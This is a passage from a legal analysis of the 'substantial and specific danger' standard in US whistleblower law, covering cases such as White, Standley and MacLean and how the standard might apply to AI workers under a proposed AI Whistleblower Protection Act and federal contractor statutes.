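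A judge who applies the Chambers factors may treat hazards differently even if their expected death tolls are the same. An expected toll is the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, so a huge number of deaths can offset a tiny probability. The statute instead requires a danger to be both substantial and specific. Consequences bear on whether it is substantial and likelihood on whether it is specific, so severe consequences don't make up for a low likelihood.

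The steady loss should meet both requirements. The rare disaster would be far more serious, but it might not be likely enough. If "likely" means more likely than not, the disaster is likely only over a period of 69 years, and few judges would call that the reasonably foreseeable future.

#### The argument for treating them differently

Supporters of the narrow reading can defend this result on grounds of evidence. Ten extra deaths a year leave records that others can check, while an estimated 1 percent annual chance of disaster is much harder to test. Ten years without a disaster would be unsurprising whether the true figure were 1 percent or 0.1 percent, but at 0.1 percent the expected toll would be only one death a year. A small error in the probability greatly changes the expected toll when the imagined disaster is enormous.

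They can add that if severity alone were enough, any employee could gain protection by imagining a bad enough outcome. Chambers's fear for the monuments would then have qualified for protection, which the Board denied.

#### The argument for protecting both

On the broad reading, a 1 percent yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is a danger. Most people would call a bridge dangerous if engineers gave it a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year. The Senate committee's reactor example supports this reading, since even a badly cooled reactor might well have less than a 1 percent chance of a deadly accident in a given year.

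Miller, the case about machines that screened luggage for explosives, is the best precedent for this side. The machines failed 10 percent of the time, but people could die only if someone also tried to get a bomb past them. If someone tried once in ten years, the yearly chance of a bomb getting through would be about 1 percent, similar to the rare disaster in the table. The Board protected the disclosure without estimating how often anyone would try.

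The outcome can therefore depend on which probability a judge considers. Many disasters require both a triggering event and a safeguard that fails to contain it. Miller and Braga could show that the safeguard was inadequate, and the Board readily accepted that bombs and mines were a real threat. In Herman, the court instead asked how often the trigger occurred. An employee who would win under the first approach could lose under this one with the same evidence.

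A judge will probably require less likelihood when the harm is more severe, but will still require some. The 2017 decision on detecting nuclear blasts supports this, since the employee lost even though few harms could be graver. An employee who warns of a rare disaster has a better chance of winning by pointing to a measured defect in a safeguard than by estimating the death toll.

An employee who discloses the steady loss is not certain to be protected either. If the 10 extra deaths occurred among 10,000 hospital patients, each patient's added risk would be 0.1 percent. A judge who followed the Board's approach to Abrahamsen's strokes could call that risk very low and deny protection, even though the deaths were certain. The employee should therefore report the number of deaths expected across the whole hospital as well as the risk to each patient.

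## Policy disagreements and the test of reasonable belief

An employee with good data can still lose if a judge decides that the warning is only a disagreement with a lawful policy. Agencies can raise this objection to almost any warning, because most decisions about safety are also decisions about money, staff or priorities.

### A dispute about college courses

The rule that agencies rely on comes from the Federal Circuit's *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), which did not involve a danger to anyone. John White ran off-duty education programmes, taught by outside colleges, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In 1992 the Air Force was preparing quality standards for the colleges, with requirements for libraries, computer systems and statistics. White told officials the standards were academically unsound and too burdensome. He said colleges were threatening to leave, which would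 deprive lower-ranking airmen of their chance to study. The Air Force moved him to an administrative job at the same pay because it had "lost confidence" in his ability to support the programme.

White claimed that he had disclosed gross mismanagement. The test of reasonable belief changed during his case, which lasted more than a decade. At first the Board asked only whether the employee knew about the conduct and whether similar employees shared his view of it. If so, that "conclusively established" a reasonable belief, according to the Department of Justice's *White v. Lachance*, a brief opposing White's request for Supreme Court review. The Federal Circuit's *Lachance v. White* (1999) replaced that approach with a disinterested observer test. The court thought that colleagues' agreement might be relevant but was not enough, and that the Board must examine the basis of the belief for itself.

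When the case came back in 2004, the court held that a lawful policy amounts to gross mismanagement only if the agency's error "is not debatable among reasonable people". White could not meet that standard. He knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 institutions, but at least 50 institutions took part, and some of the 13 objected only to particular requirements. A 1995 Air Force report called the programme's benefits "insignificant" compared with the extra work and cost, but its author testified that reasonable experts could disagree, and White's lawyer conceded this at oral argument.

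The Federal Circuit rejected two even stricter rules. The government had argued that criticism of a policy is protected only if the policy is unlawful or a gross waste of funds, and the Board had required an error to be "blatant". Under White, an employee need not show that everyone opposed the policy, and can also win by showing that it was sensible when adopted but has continued through inertia.

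In Chambers 2008, the Federal Circuit confined White's rule to gross mismanagement, and the wording of the statute supports that limit. The White court justified its strict test partly by noting that Congress had replaced "mismanagement" with "gross mismanagement" in 1989. The danger clause does not contain the word "gross", and its adjectives, "substantial" and "specific", already screen out weak claims. White also exempts reports of lawbreaking from the rule, because an employee can reasonably believe that a violation has occurred even if others would dispute it. The same is true of danger, since two chemists may reasonably disagree about whether a well is contaminated.

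Even for gross mismanagement, the rule has critics. In a footnote to its 2012 report, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs warned that judges could read "not debatable" as requiring proof that the misconduct happened, when the employee needs only a reasonable belief that it did. The Federal Circuit (2025) nevertheless quoted the rule again in Yomi, the Navy technician's case.

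### The 2012 definition of "disclosure"

The statute's current limit on policy disagreements began with a concern managers raised at a Senate hearing in 2003. The Senior Executives Association worried that a broader law would protect employees who simply disagreed with their supervisors' lawful decisions. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs agreed to what it called "one narrow, reasonable limitation", and Congress enacted it in section 102 of the 2012 Act.

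The resulting definition of a disclosure, in section 2302(a)(2)(D), covers any "formal or informal communication or transmission" but excludes communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority". Such a communication still counts if the employee reasonably believes it is evidence of one of the five listed wrongs, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

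Taken literally, this exclusion should never change the result of a claim under paragraph (8), the main whistleblower provision, because it applies only to employees who lack the required belief, and their disclosures are not protected under paragraph (8) anyway. But the definition makes clear that a judge who finds a policy disagreement must still ask about danger. The committee intended this, writing that protection applies "regardless of whether the information arguably relates to a policy decision".

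The Merit Systems Protection Board's leading decision on the definition is *Webb v. Department of the Interior* (2015). Under *Webb*, general philosophical or policy disagreements are not protected unless they "separately constitute a protected disclosure". The quoted wording is from *Emmenegger v. Department of the Interior* (2022), in which one of the Board's administrative judges applied *Webb*. The agency had removed Eveline Emmenegger, a research microbiologist at a federal fisheries laboratory, for unacceptable performance and then rescinded the removal. She relied on 17 disclosures, and the judge found that she had proved reprisal.

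Webb also describes a protected employee as one who reasonably believes the information shows a listed wrong "rather than a policy disagreement". That wording is less careful because it suggests that a warning must be one or the other, when Teresa Chambers's statement about the parkway was both.

### The satellite engineer

The Merit Systems Protection Board's decision in *Standley v. Department of Energy* (2017) shows how judges apply the definition to an alleged danger. Vaughn Standley was an engineer in the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. In January 2014 he told his supervisor that the government needed to field SABRS3, a satellite instrument for detecting nuclear explosions in space. In August, according to the decision, the supervisor said he had decided to stop funding it. The department later passed Standley over for a director's job, and he alleged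 that this was reprisal.

Standley argued that ending the project would break a 2008 law requiring the government to maintain its ability to detect nuclear explosions from space. The Board replied that the law put this duty on the Secretary of Defense, not the Energy Department, and did not require any particular device. It accepted that a delayed response to a nuclear explosion in space would endanger the public, but considered such an explosion merely possible.

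He made two further arguments that matter beyond his case. The first was that the 2012 Act had made the *Chambers* factors obsolete. The Board disagreed because the factors help to decide whether an employee's belief in a danger is reasonable. The second was that the administrative judge had wrongly relied on *O'Donnell v. Department of Agriculture* (2013), a gross mismanagement case, to reject a claim about danger. This was a good objection, since the Federal Circuit had corrected the same mistake in 2008. The Board repeated that "fairly debatable" policy disputes are unprotected, but it then cited *Webb* and found that the appellant had not nonfrivolously alleged a reasonable belief in danger, so the result did not depend on *O'Donnell*.

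The Federal Circuit affirmed in *Standley v. MSPB* (2017). It called the matter a policy dispute, then rejected the danger claim "for many of the same reasons": an interagency committee had discretion over the project, and senior military officials opposed funding it. These facts help show that nobody broke the law, but they have little bearing on how likely a nuclear explosion in space is, or how much harm would follow if the instrument were missing.

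Another, better reason for the court's decision was that the Board had found that Standley alleged neither quantifiable harm nor a likelihood of harm, and he did not challenge that finding on appeal. The case is therefore weak support for the idea that careful official deliberation defeats a claim of danger. The court also softened the old summary of Herman, writing that disclosing a danger "only potentially arising in the future" is unprotected if the danger is not "substantial and specific".

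### When experts disagree

When qualified experts are evenly split, an engineer cannot prove gross mismanagement under White but may well have a reasonable belief in a danger. Under White, the claim fails if a reasonable person could disagree with the engineer's criticism, while the reasonable belief test is met if a reasonable person could share the engineer's belief.

This depends on the word "could", which appears in both Lachance and the statute. In Yomi, the Federal Circuit quoted an earlier opinion that based the test on what a disinterested observer "would" conclude. An agency's lawyer could cite "would" to argue that the employee's view must be the one most experts would reach. The statute's wording should prevail, and the difference did not affect the outcome of Yomi's case.

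#### What the employee knew

In White, the Federal Circuit limited the observer to facts that the employee knew or could readily learn. It concluded that an agency cannot defeat the belief with information that the employee could not reasonably have obtained, and that later reports matter only for what they reveal about the information available at the time. If an engineer warns that a bridge is dangerous, neither a collapse nor a clean inspection a year later proves whether the engineer's belief was reasonable. White concerned gross mismanagement, but these points follow from the observer test, which also covers danger.

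Expertise can count against an employee, as it did for Collier, because an expert knows more and can readily learn more. A structural engineer, for example, can check a load calculation that a clerk could not follow. *Lachance* cites a 1992 case, *Haley v. Department of the Treasury*, in which an examiner's experience and the clear language of the rules made his claim "untenable". Because the Board must look at the reasons for a belief, a letter signed by ten colleagues who have not studied the data does little to show that the belief is reasonable.

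Agencies have experts too, and in 1999 the Federal Circuit made their judgment much harder to challenge. It wrote that judges should presume officials do their jobs properly unless there is "irrefragable proof" (proof nobody could refute) to the contrary. The court abandoned this requirement in 2004. Since 2012 the statute has let an employee rebut any such presumption with "substantial evidence", which can be less than a preponderance, so an agency cannot win merely because senior people approved a design.

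#### Mistakes and accepted risks

According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, protection for reasonable mistakes has been a cornerstone of the law since 1978. Whether a mistake is reasonable depends partly on its source. An engineer misled by a faulty sensor can still have a reasonable belief, but one who never checked the sensor's published error rate may not. Standley's mistake about the 2008 law was of the second kind, because the law's text named the official responsible.

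If the agency has already studied the risk, the study can help either side. A study that finds harm improbable is a serious obstacle for an employee who has read it or could easily have done so, unless the employee can answer it with, for example, newer data or a flaw in the method. But if the study finds that harm is likely and officials accept the risk to save money, the agency's own experts agree with the employee about the danger, and the officials have only judged that avoiding it isn't worth the cost.

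A manager's reason for a decision matters in the same way. In a case the Federal Circuit reviewed, an employee named Elkassir admitted he understood that his manager had added layers of review to reduce errors, but he disagreed with the decision. The administrative judge found that he had no reasonable belief in gross mismanagement or abuse of authority. In a danger case, knowing the manager's reason should count against the employee only if that reason also suggests that harm is unlikely. Knowing that the agency can't afford a repair, for example, gives the employee no reason to think harm is less likely.

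### Two engineers and a floodgate

Suppose two qualified engineers, Reed and Shah, inspect a floodgate at a federal dam above a town. The gate must open in a severe flood, and both estimate a 5 percent chance of such a flood each year. The gate's motor has failed to start in 3 of its last 60 tests, including 2 of the last 10.

Shah uses all 60 tests because ten are very few. Even if the motor had not changed, at least two of the three failures would fall in the latest ten about 7 percent of the time. Reed uses only the latest ten because water began leaking onto the wiring just before them.

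| | Shah | Reed |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the tests used | 3 of 60 | 2 of 10 |
| Chance that the gate fails when needed | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of a severe flood in any year | 5% | 5% |
| Chance in any year of a flood with the gate shut | 0.25% | 1% |
| Chance of this within 10 years | about 2.5% | about 10% |

The agency accepts Shah's estimate and postpones a new motor for five years so that it can repair other dams. Reed gives her test results to the town's mayor, and the agency moves her to a desk job.

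Reed cannot show gross mismanagement, because Shah's view is reasonable. But Shah's view does not defeat her claim of danger. The leak gives her a good reason to treat the recent tests separately, so a disinterested observer could accept her estimate. She must then show that the danger is substantial and specific if her estimate is right. The flooding of a town is clearly serious, and she has named the gate and measured its failures. The agency has a better argument than Shah's disagreement, which is that a risk of 1 percent a year is too low, and a judge might accept it.

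A few changes to the facts would alter the result:

- If a maintenance log that Reed could easily open showed that a contractor had rewired the motor, and that it had since passed 30 tests, her belief would probably be unreasonable.
- If the contractor had reported the repair only to her superiors, her belief would be wrong but still reasonable.
- If Shah accepted her 1 percent but thought the money would save more lives at another dam, the two would agree about the danger and disagree only about priorities. Her case would then be stronger, because the agency's own expert would have confirmed her estimate.
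- If she told the mayor only that her dam deserved the money more than others did, without mentioning the gate, she would have expressed a policy disagreement and nothing else.

### Who runs the project

The agency's best argument in Reed's case is that it needs staff who will carry out a decision once it is made. In 1999 the Federal Circuit wrote that administrators are entitled to "loyal, professional service" from staff who will not have to answer for the results. A large technical agency will nearly always employ someone qualified who thinks a given decision is unsafe, and that person may be a poor choice to carry it out. The Air Force said it moved White for this reason. If the law had protected his statements, the Air Force would have had to prove that it would have moved him anyway, which is close to impossible when the statements were the reason for the move. A reasonable dissenter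 could therefore keep a central post on a project he or she opposes.

Reed's best answer is that the agency's approach would make the protection nearly useless for experts. If reasonable disagreement were enough to remove protection, an agency could defeat almost any warning by finding one competent engineer to approve the decision. Congress listed danger among the exceptions to the policy exclusion, so it must have expected some protected warnings to concern lawful policies. A judge also has to decide only whether an informed outsider could agree with Reed, not which engineer is right.

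Reed has the better argument on the statute's wording. The agency is right that protecting her may require it to keep a critic in a sensitive job. But this burden is limited, because the WPA protects her disclosure and not everything she does afterwards. If she refused to operate the gate on the agency's schedule, the agency could still move her by proving that it would have done so for the refusal alone.

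## National security and secret information

Reed could take her test results to the mayor because they were not secret. Many of the people best placed to notice a grave danger, such as air marshals and weapons engineers, handle information that the government keeps from the public. Under the WPA, their protection depends on both what they disclose and to whom.

### Who may hear a secret

One of the WPA's two secrecy limits covers disclosures "specifically prohibited by law". The other covers information, mostly classified, that an executive order specifically requires to be kept secret for national defence or foreign affairs.

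Both limits appear in subparagraph (A) of section 2302(b)(8), which covers disclosures in general. Subparagraph (B) contains neither limit, so it protects disclosures to OSC, an inspector general or an official designated by the agency head even if the information is classified. Subparagraph (C) covers disclosures to Congress, and whether it protects a disclosure of classified information depends partly on which agency classified the information.

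The table assumes that the employee reasonably believes the information shows a substantial and specific danger or another listed wrong.

| Information | Press or public | OSC, inspector general or designated official | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secrecy rule applies | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Only an agency regulation forbids disclosure | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| A statute specifically prohibits disclosure | Unprotected | Protected | Protected if unclassified |
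| Classified by the head of an agency outside the intelligence community | Unprotected | Protected | Protected unless it reveals intelligence sources and methods |
| Other classified information | Unprotected | Protected | Outside subparagraph (C) |

The confidential channels have drawbacks. OSC normally sends a disclosure it finds well founded to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and report back, so the agency that created the danger investigates itself. If the disclosure contains secret foreign intelligence, the Special Counsel must instead pass it to the president's national security adviser and the two congressional intelligence committees. The WPA also protects only against personnel actions, so an employee who emails classified files to an inspector general from a home computer could still be prosecuted for mishandling them.

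### The cancelled missions

The second row of the table comes from *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), in which the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had gone to the press. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the department warned in July 2003 that al Qaeda might hijack passenger flights, possibly before the end of the summer. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) then briefed every air marshal in person. An official told MacLean that the hijackers planned to smuggle weapons through foreign airports in camera equipment or children's toys, overpower the crew or the marshals, and fly the planes into targets on the East Coast.

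A few days later, MacLean, who was based in Las Vegas, received a text message cancelling all overnight missions from the city until early August. He thought this was dangerous. He also thought it was illegal, because a federal statute required marshals on high-risk flights and gave priority to long nonstop ones. His supervisor said there was no more money for hotels, and an agent in the inspector general's office told him nothing could be done.

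MacLean then told an MSNBC reporter about the cancellations. The resulting story led several members of Congress to criticise TSA, which put marshals back on the flights within 24 hours.

TSA did not know who had spoken to MSNBC. In September 2004, MacLean appeared in disguise on NBC to criticise the marshals' dress code, and colleagues recognised his voice. During the investigation, he admitted to the earlier disclosure in a sworn statement. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Robert J. MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security* (2010) quotes his statement that he had "NO REGRETS" about going to a responsible reporter after his superiors, the inspector general and his members of Congress had ignored him.

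TSA proposed to remove him on three charges but upheld only one, the unauthorised disclosure of "sensitive security information". TSA defines this unclassified category by regulation, and it includes details of air marshals' deployments. TSA removed him in April 2006 but did not formally apply the label to the text message until that August. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the label in 2008 because the regulation had already covered such details in 2003.

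### Whether a regulation is "law"

MacLean argued before the Board that the WPA protected his disclosure. In 2009 the Board held that the TSA regulation had the force of law, so the disclosure was "specifically prohibited by law". By 2011 it had reversed its position on regulations, but it still ruled against him because this regulation rested on a statute. The statute required TSA to prescribe regulations prohibiting the disclosure of information if its head decided that disclosure would harm transport security.

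The Federal Circuit vacated the decision in 2013. In *MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security* (FindLaw), the court took its test of a specific prohibition from the Senate's 1978 report. A statute qualifies if it leaves no discretion about withholding the information, sets particular criteria for withholding it, or names particular types of matter to be withheld. The court gave two examples of statutes that qualify, the law on the confidentiality of tax returns and the Trade Secrets Act, which penalises federal employees for revealing companies' confidential processes and finances. It thought the TSA statute was too general, but called this "a very close case".

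The Supreme Court affirmed by seven votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the secrecy limit uses only the word "law", while section 2302 uses "law, rule, or regulation" nine times, including once in the same sentence as the limit. This suggested to him that Congress meant to exclude regulations from the limit. He added that a broader meaning would let an agency escape the WPA by writing a regulation against whistleblowing. The Federal Circuit had found direct evidence that Congress feared this, because Congress deleted "rule, or regulation" from the secrecy limit in a draft of the 1978 Act.

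Roberts also rejected the argument that the statute itself prohibited the disclosure. The statute authorised TSA to decide what to prohibit, and that decision required real judgement. The government had conceded this when it said that a marshal could reveal that important flights would go unprotected, but not which ones.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, agreed with the other seven justices that a regulation is not "law" but thought the statute itself prohibited the disclosure. She argued that Congress had written that TSA "shall" prescribe the regulations, and had left it discretion only to identify what fell within the ban. Her best evidence was the 1978 Senate report, which named only two statutes that would remove protection. One of them made the director of central intelligence responsible for protecting sources and methods, and it also left the details to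 an official. That is a good answer to the majority's view that the statute did not itself prohibit the disclosure.

The government had warned that a ruling for MacLean would let each of 60,000 TSA employees judge whether to disclose security secrets, though most would not know why the agency had made a given decision. Roberts called the concern legitimate but left it to Congress, which could prohibit such disclosures by statute, and to the president, who could do so by executive order. Sotomayor pointed out that rewording one sentence of the TSA statute would probably have changed the result.

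Under the ruling, an agency cannot remove civil servants' WPA protection merely by writing a regulation that makes its safety tests of AI models confidential. But if an official learns a company's confidential methods while testing its model, the Trade Secrets Act may well bar publishing them. The official could safely disclose the methods to OSC or an inspector general, and could perhaps describe the danger in public without revealing how the model works.

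### The danger the Supreme Court did not decide

Neither appeals court ruling decided whether the cancelled missions were a substantial and specific danger. The Board had never addressed the question, and the Federal Circuit sent the case back partly so that the Board could do so.

The case went to Franklin Kang, the administrative judge who had upheld the removal in 2010. In August 2015, Kang ordered the department to show why he should not find that MacLean had proved his whistleblowing defence, according to Carswell (2015), *'100 percent vindication'*, a repost of an Orange County Register story. In November, he cancelled the removal and ordered back pay with interest, according to Government Executive's *Air Marshal Whistleblower Wins Job Restoration With Back Pay* (2015). The order became final that December, according to a filing by MacLean's lawyers, Guyer and Devine (2016), *Appellant's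 Response to Board's Order of November 30, 2016*.

MacLean had alleged both a danger and a breach of the statute on high-risk flights, and either could have supported the defence. Government Executive's account does not specify which one persuaded Kang. Even if it did, an administrative judge's decision sets no precedent, so the case is very weak authority on danger, although it is strong authority on secrecy.

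MacLean's claim of danger looks strong under the Chambers factors. An attack would have killed many people, and officials had warned of one within weeks. His disclosure also combined two specific facts, a current alert and a gap in protection on particular dates, whereas Teresa Chambers had told the press only that she feared for the monuments. Likelihood was his weakest point, because the briefing did not single out flights from Las Vegas.

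The department had two other replies. The Air Marshal Service later said that the text message did not reflect its director's final decision and that no overnight missions were cancelled. This should not count against MacLean, who had a written order and a supervisor's explanation for it. The government also argued that his disclosure created a danger of its own, because even the possibility of a marshal on board deters hijackers. The Federal Circuit took this argument seriously when it reviewed the penalty. But the WPA has no provision for weighing the danger a disclosure reveals against the danger it causes. Apart from the channels it specifies, it restricts harmful disclosures through the two secrecy limits, and neither applied to MacLean's.

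TSA dismissed MacLean again in March 2019. He maintained that the agency was still retaliating against him, according to Government Executive's *TSA Air Marshal Whistleblower Fired for Second Time* (2019).

### Employees of the intelligence agencies

MacLean could use the WPA because Congress had not excluded TSA from it. An analyst at the CIA or the National Security Agency (NSA) who noticed the same gap would have to rely on 50 U.S.C. § 3234, which Congress enacted in 2014. This law uses the same danger standard, "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and does not mention a danger to national security.

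The main difference is who may receive the disclosure. Section 3234 protects lawful disclosures to supervisors with responsibility for the matter, the head of the agency, the Director of National Intelligence, the relevant inspectors general, and the congressional intelligence committees or their members. It does not protect disclosures to the press, even of unclassified information. The executive branch enforces the section, so an employee cannot bring an individual right of action before the Board. Inspectors general handle most complaints and publish little of their reasoning, which is one reason the case law on the danger standard involves hospitals and police forces instead of intelligence agencies.

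Section 3234 is also more generous in that it protects reports of "mismanagement" even if it is not "gross". An NSA engineer who finds that a foreign government could read American military messages may have trouble showing a danger to public safety, but can probably show mismanagement.

Two related laws cover gaps in the WPA. FBI employees have their own provision, 5 U.S.C. § 2303, which also contains the danger standard. A 2014 provision bars officials from revoking a security clearance in reprisal for a protected disclosure, though the employee must pursue the complaint within the executive branch.

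A 1998 law lets intelligence employees take classified complaints to Congress through an inspector general. It uses a different threshold, an "urgent concern", which includes a "serious or flagrant problem" in an intelligence activity but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A complaint can therefore meet the danger standard but not qualify for this route, for instance if the danger is unrelated to intelligence work.

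### What "national security" would add

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would add "national security" to the danger standard but does not define the term. No court has applied this wider standard as law because it comes from a bill.

Decisions under the WPA show that the older wording already covers many security threats. Johnston's claim about weapons exercises, Miller's claim about luggage screening and the Merit Systems Protection Board case about checkpoint stanchions all involved national security in the ordinary sense. Braga's warning about body armour shows that the danger can be to soldiers. In all four cases, people could be injured or killed.

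The extra words would matter most where a loss weakens the country's defences without directly hurting anyone. For example, an engineer at a company that sells the Navy an AI system for finding ships in satellite images might discover that a pattern painted on a deck makes the system miss the ship. If there is a 30 percent chance that a hostile navy will exploit this within a year, and a 5 percent chance that the hidden ships will then cause deaths, the chance of deaths is 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5 percent. A judge applying the Chambers factors might think that too low. But if hiding the ships is itself a harm to national security, the relevant chance is 30 percent.

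Standley, the engineer who wanted a new satellite instrument, might also have had a better case under the wider wording. The Board thought a nuclear explosion in space was only a possibility, but a reduced ability to detect one could have been a present harm to defence. He would still have needed to show that the loss was substantial, and the senior officers who opposed funding the instrument would have been strong witnesses against him.

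The addition would help less with the most familiar security worry about AI, that a foreign government will steal an advanced model. The bill has a separate category for security lapses that could allow such thefts, which does not require a substantial and specific danger.

### Where a definition could come from

A court would probably start with the words "substantial" and "specific." The bill applies them to national security just as it does to public safety, so judges could use the Chambers factors with little change. But those factors do not show what counts as a harm to national security.

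The Supreme Court read "national security" narrowly in *Cole v. Young* (1956). The government had dismissed Kendrick Cole, a food and drug inspector, under a law that let agencies summarily dismiss employees "in the interest of the national security". The Court held that the law covered only activities directly concerned with protecting the nation from "internal subversion or foreign aggression", and not everything that strengthens the country by improving the general welfare. The Court had a reason to read the words narrowly because the law gave the government power to dismiss people. A judge might read them more broadly in a law that protects employees.

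The rules on classified information are another possible source. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, defines national security as "the national defense or foreign relations of the United States". An official may classify information only if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The "secret" level requires serious damage. A judge could borrow this scale by asking a whistleblower to describe particular damage to defence or foreign relations, and by treating serious damage as substantial. But the scale measures harm from releasing information, and a defective AI system may cause a different kind of harm.

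### The argument over the wider wording

Supporters of the addition can point out that private AI workers need it more than civil servants do. A civil servant who sees a threat to national defence can often report it as gross mismanagement or an abuse of authority. The AI WPA lacks those categories. It protects only reports of violations of federal law, failures to respond appropriately to a danger, and security lapses that could allow theft. The Navy engineer's discovery might not involve a violation, and without the words "national security" the engineer would have to predict deaths to be protected.

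The bill also limits the harm a broad phrase could do. It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people within the company, but not to the press. It covers only a "lawful act", so it does not protect a worker who unlawfully reveals classified information. The government's main concern in MacLean, that individual employees would decide which secrets to publish, therefore has little force here.

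The worry about open-endedness is harder to dismiss. Employees on opposite sides of nearly any dispute about AI could invoke national security. One might say that publishing a model's weights would help a hostile state, and another that withholding them would let that state overtake American companies. A complaint that the company "is not doing enough" to keep the United States ahead would be the national security version of the Senate's EPA example. The word "specific" should exclude that complaint, but it would be less likely to exclude a detailed forecast of strategic decline, which can name companies, models and dates and still be mostly guesswork.

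Judges are also unused to testing claims about national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a security clearance. The Federal Circuit extended this rule in *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013) to the Defense Department's decisions about who may hold jobs it labels sensitive, even if the jobs involve no classified information. One of the two employees worked for the department's grocery stores. These cases concern the government's decisions about its own staff, so they should not require a court to defer to a private AI company. They could still make a judge reluctant to find a danger where defence officials had said there was none.

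A definition like the one in *Cole* would address much of this worry. Limiting the phrase to foreign attack, subversion and the ability to defend against them would protect the Navy engineer and exclude most arguments about economic competition. It would also exclude some real harms that the executive order's definition would include, such as serious damage to relations with an ally.

No definition of "substantial and specific danger" would help an employee whose evidence must stay secret. In 2002 the FBI ended the contract of Sibel Edmonds, a translator who had reported security problems in her unit. She sued, and in 2004 a federal judge dismissed the case because the government had invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court if disclosure would harm national security. The Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that her allegations had at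 least contributed to the FBI's decision. The AI WPA lets workers sue in federal court but provides no procedure for secret evidence, so the government could intervene in a worker's case against an AI company and claim the same privilege.

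## The same words in laws for contractors and private employers

Edmonds worked for the FBI under a contract, and the WPA does not cover contractors' staff. Two federal statutes now extend the danger standard to people who work for most federal contractors. An Energy Department regulation has done the same at that department's sites since 1992, and New York has used almost identical words in a law for private employers since 1984. These laws are the best evidence of whether the precedents of the Board and the Federal Circuit apply when other laws use the phrase.

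### Two statutes for contractors' staff

Section 4712 of title 41 covers contractors to most civilian agencies, and section 4701 of title 10 covers contractors to the Defense Department and NASA. The federal procurement rule *Scope of subpart* also puts the Coast Guard under section 4701. Both statutes protect employees of subcontractors and grantees too, so a university researcher paid from a federal grant has much the same rights as an engineer at a defence company. Congress passed section 4712 in January 2013 as a four-year trial. In 2016 it made the section permanent and added subgrantees and personal services contractors, as a House of Representatives report had described.

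Neither statute protects a disclosure to the press. Employees may go to a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the federal officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, or a court or grand jury. They may also tell a manager or other employee of the company whose job is to "investigate, discover, or address misconduct". Under these rules, Teresa Chambers's email to a House subcommittee's staffer would probably have qualified, but her newspaper interview would not have.

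The wording about misconduct could cause problems for warnings given inside a company, because a danger often involves no misconduct. An engineer who warns only a colleague on the safety research team may not have told anyone on the list.

An employee who faces reprisal has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate and report. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide, and can order the company to reinstate the employee and pay damages and legal costs. If the agency denies relief, or has issued no order after 210 days, the employee can sue the company in a federal district court, which considers the case afresh. Either side can ask for a jury, an option civil servants do not have before the Board.

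Both statutes take their burdens of proof from section 1221(e) of title 5, so a company that claims it would have taken the same action anyway faces the same heavy burden as an agency. Under section 4712, no employment agreement can waive these rights. But the Fifth Circuit held in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020) that an employer could still enforce an agreement to arbitrate such claims.

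### Dangers unrelated to the contract

Of the five categories in section 4712, only the danger clause doesn't mention a federal contract, a grant or federal funds. Section 4701, as govinfo prints it, separates the clause from contracts even more clearly by making it its own item, after a list about Defense Department contracts and another about NASA contracts.

Courts usually assume that Congress acts deliberately when it leaves out words that it used a line earlier. If they read the statutes that way, a company that sells accounting software to NASA could not legally punish an engineer for telling NASA's inspector general that the company's insulin pumps give the wrong dose. The engineer is "an employee of a contractor" and the disclosure is about a danger, even though the pumps have nothing to do with NASA.

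Some lawyers have described the statutes more narrowly. A practice note from an employment firm (Zuckerman Law, 2014) limited them to disclosures of "waste, fraud, and abuse" in federal contracts and grants. The firm's *Whistleblower Protection Law for Employees of Government Contractors and Grantees* describes the people covered as those "performing work on a government contract or grant". Neither limit appears in the danger clause or in the words "an employee of a contractor".

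A company could still reasonably argue for a narrower reading. Complaints under section 4712 go to the inspector general of "the executive agency involved", which suggests that the agency should have some connection to the matter. A judge may also doubt that Congress meant to cover every worker at every firm that has sold the government even minor supplies.

The history of the defence statute helps the employee. The version in the U.S. Code's *Contractor employees* (2007) protected only reports of "a substantial violation of law related to a contract". Congress amended it in January 2008, and the later text in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2409* covers reports of danger without requiring a link to a contract. Because the later text kept that requirement for violations of law, Congress probably left it out of the danger clause deliberately.

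### AI companies and "other transactions"

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). Most reports called the awards contracts, but The Decoder reported that they were "Prototype Other Transaction Agreements", a flexible arrangement outside the standard procurement rules.

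This could determine whether section 4701 protects the companies' employees, because the section defines a contractor as a person "awarded a contract with an agency". Halchin (2011) wrote in *Other Transaction (OT) Authority*, a report for Congress, that an other transaction "is not a contract, grant, or cooperative agreement". Westlaw (2018) quotes a similar description from GAO. If that description controls, an other transaction would not by itself make a company a contractor or a grantee, so it would not bring the company's employees under section 4701.

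*Other Transactions Are Government Contracts* (2019) argues the opposite, that the power to make an other transaction is "at bottom, the authority to create a government contract". This view fits the ordinary meaning of "contract", since both sides exchange binding promises. But Congress created these agreements so that agencies could avoid many of the rules for procurement contracts, and a company could argue that section 4701 is one of those rules. Lawyers also still disagree about the status of these agreements when a losing bidder challenges an award. McCarty (2026), in *Seeking Connection to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement*, describes a "legal gray zone" over which courts can hear such challenges. A ruling on that question would not necessarily decide who counts as a contractor's employee.

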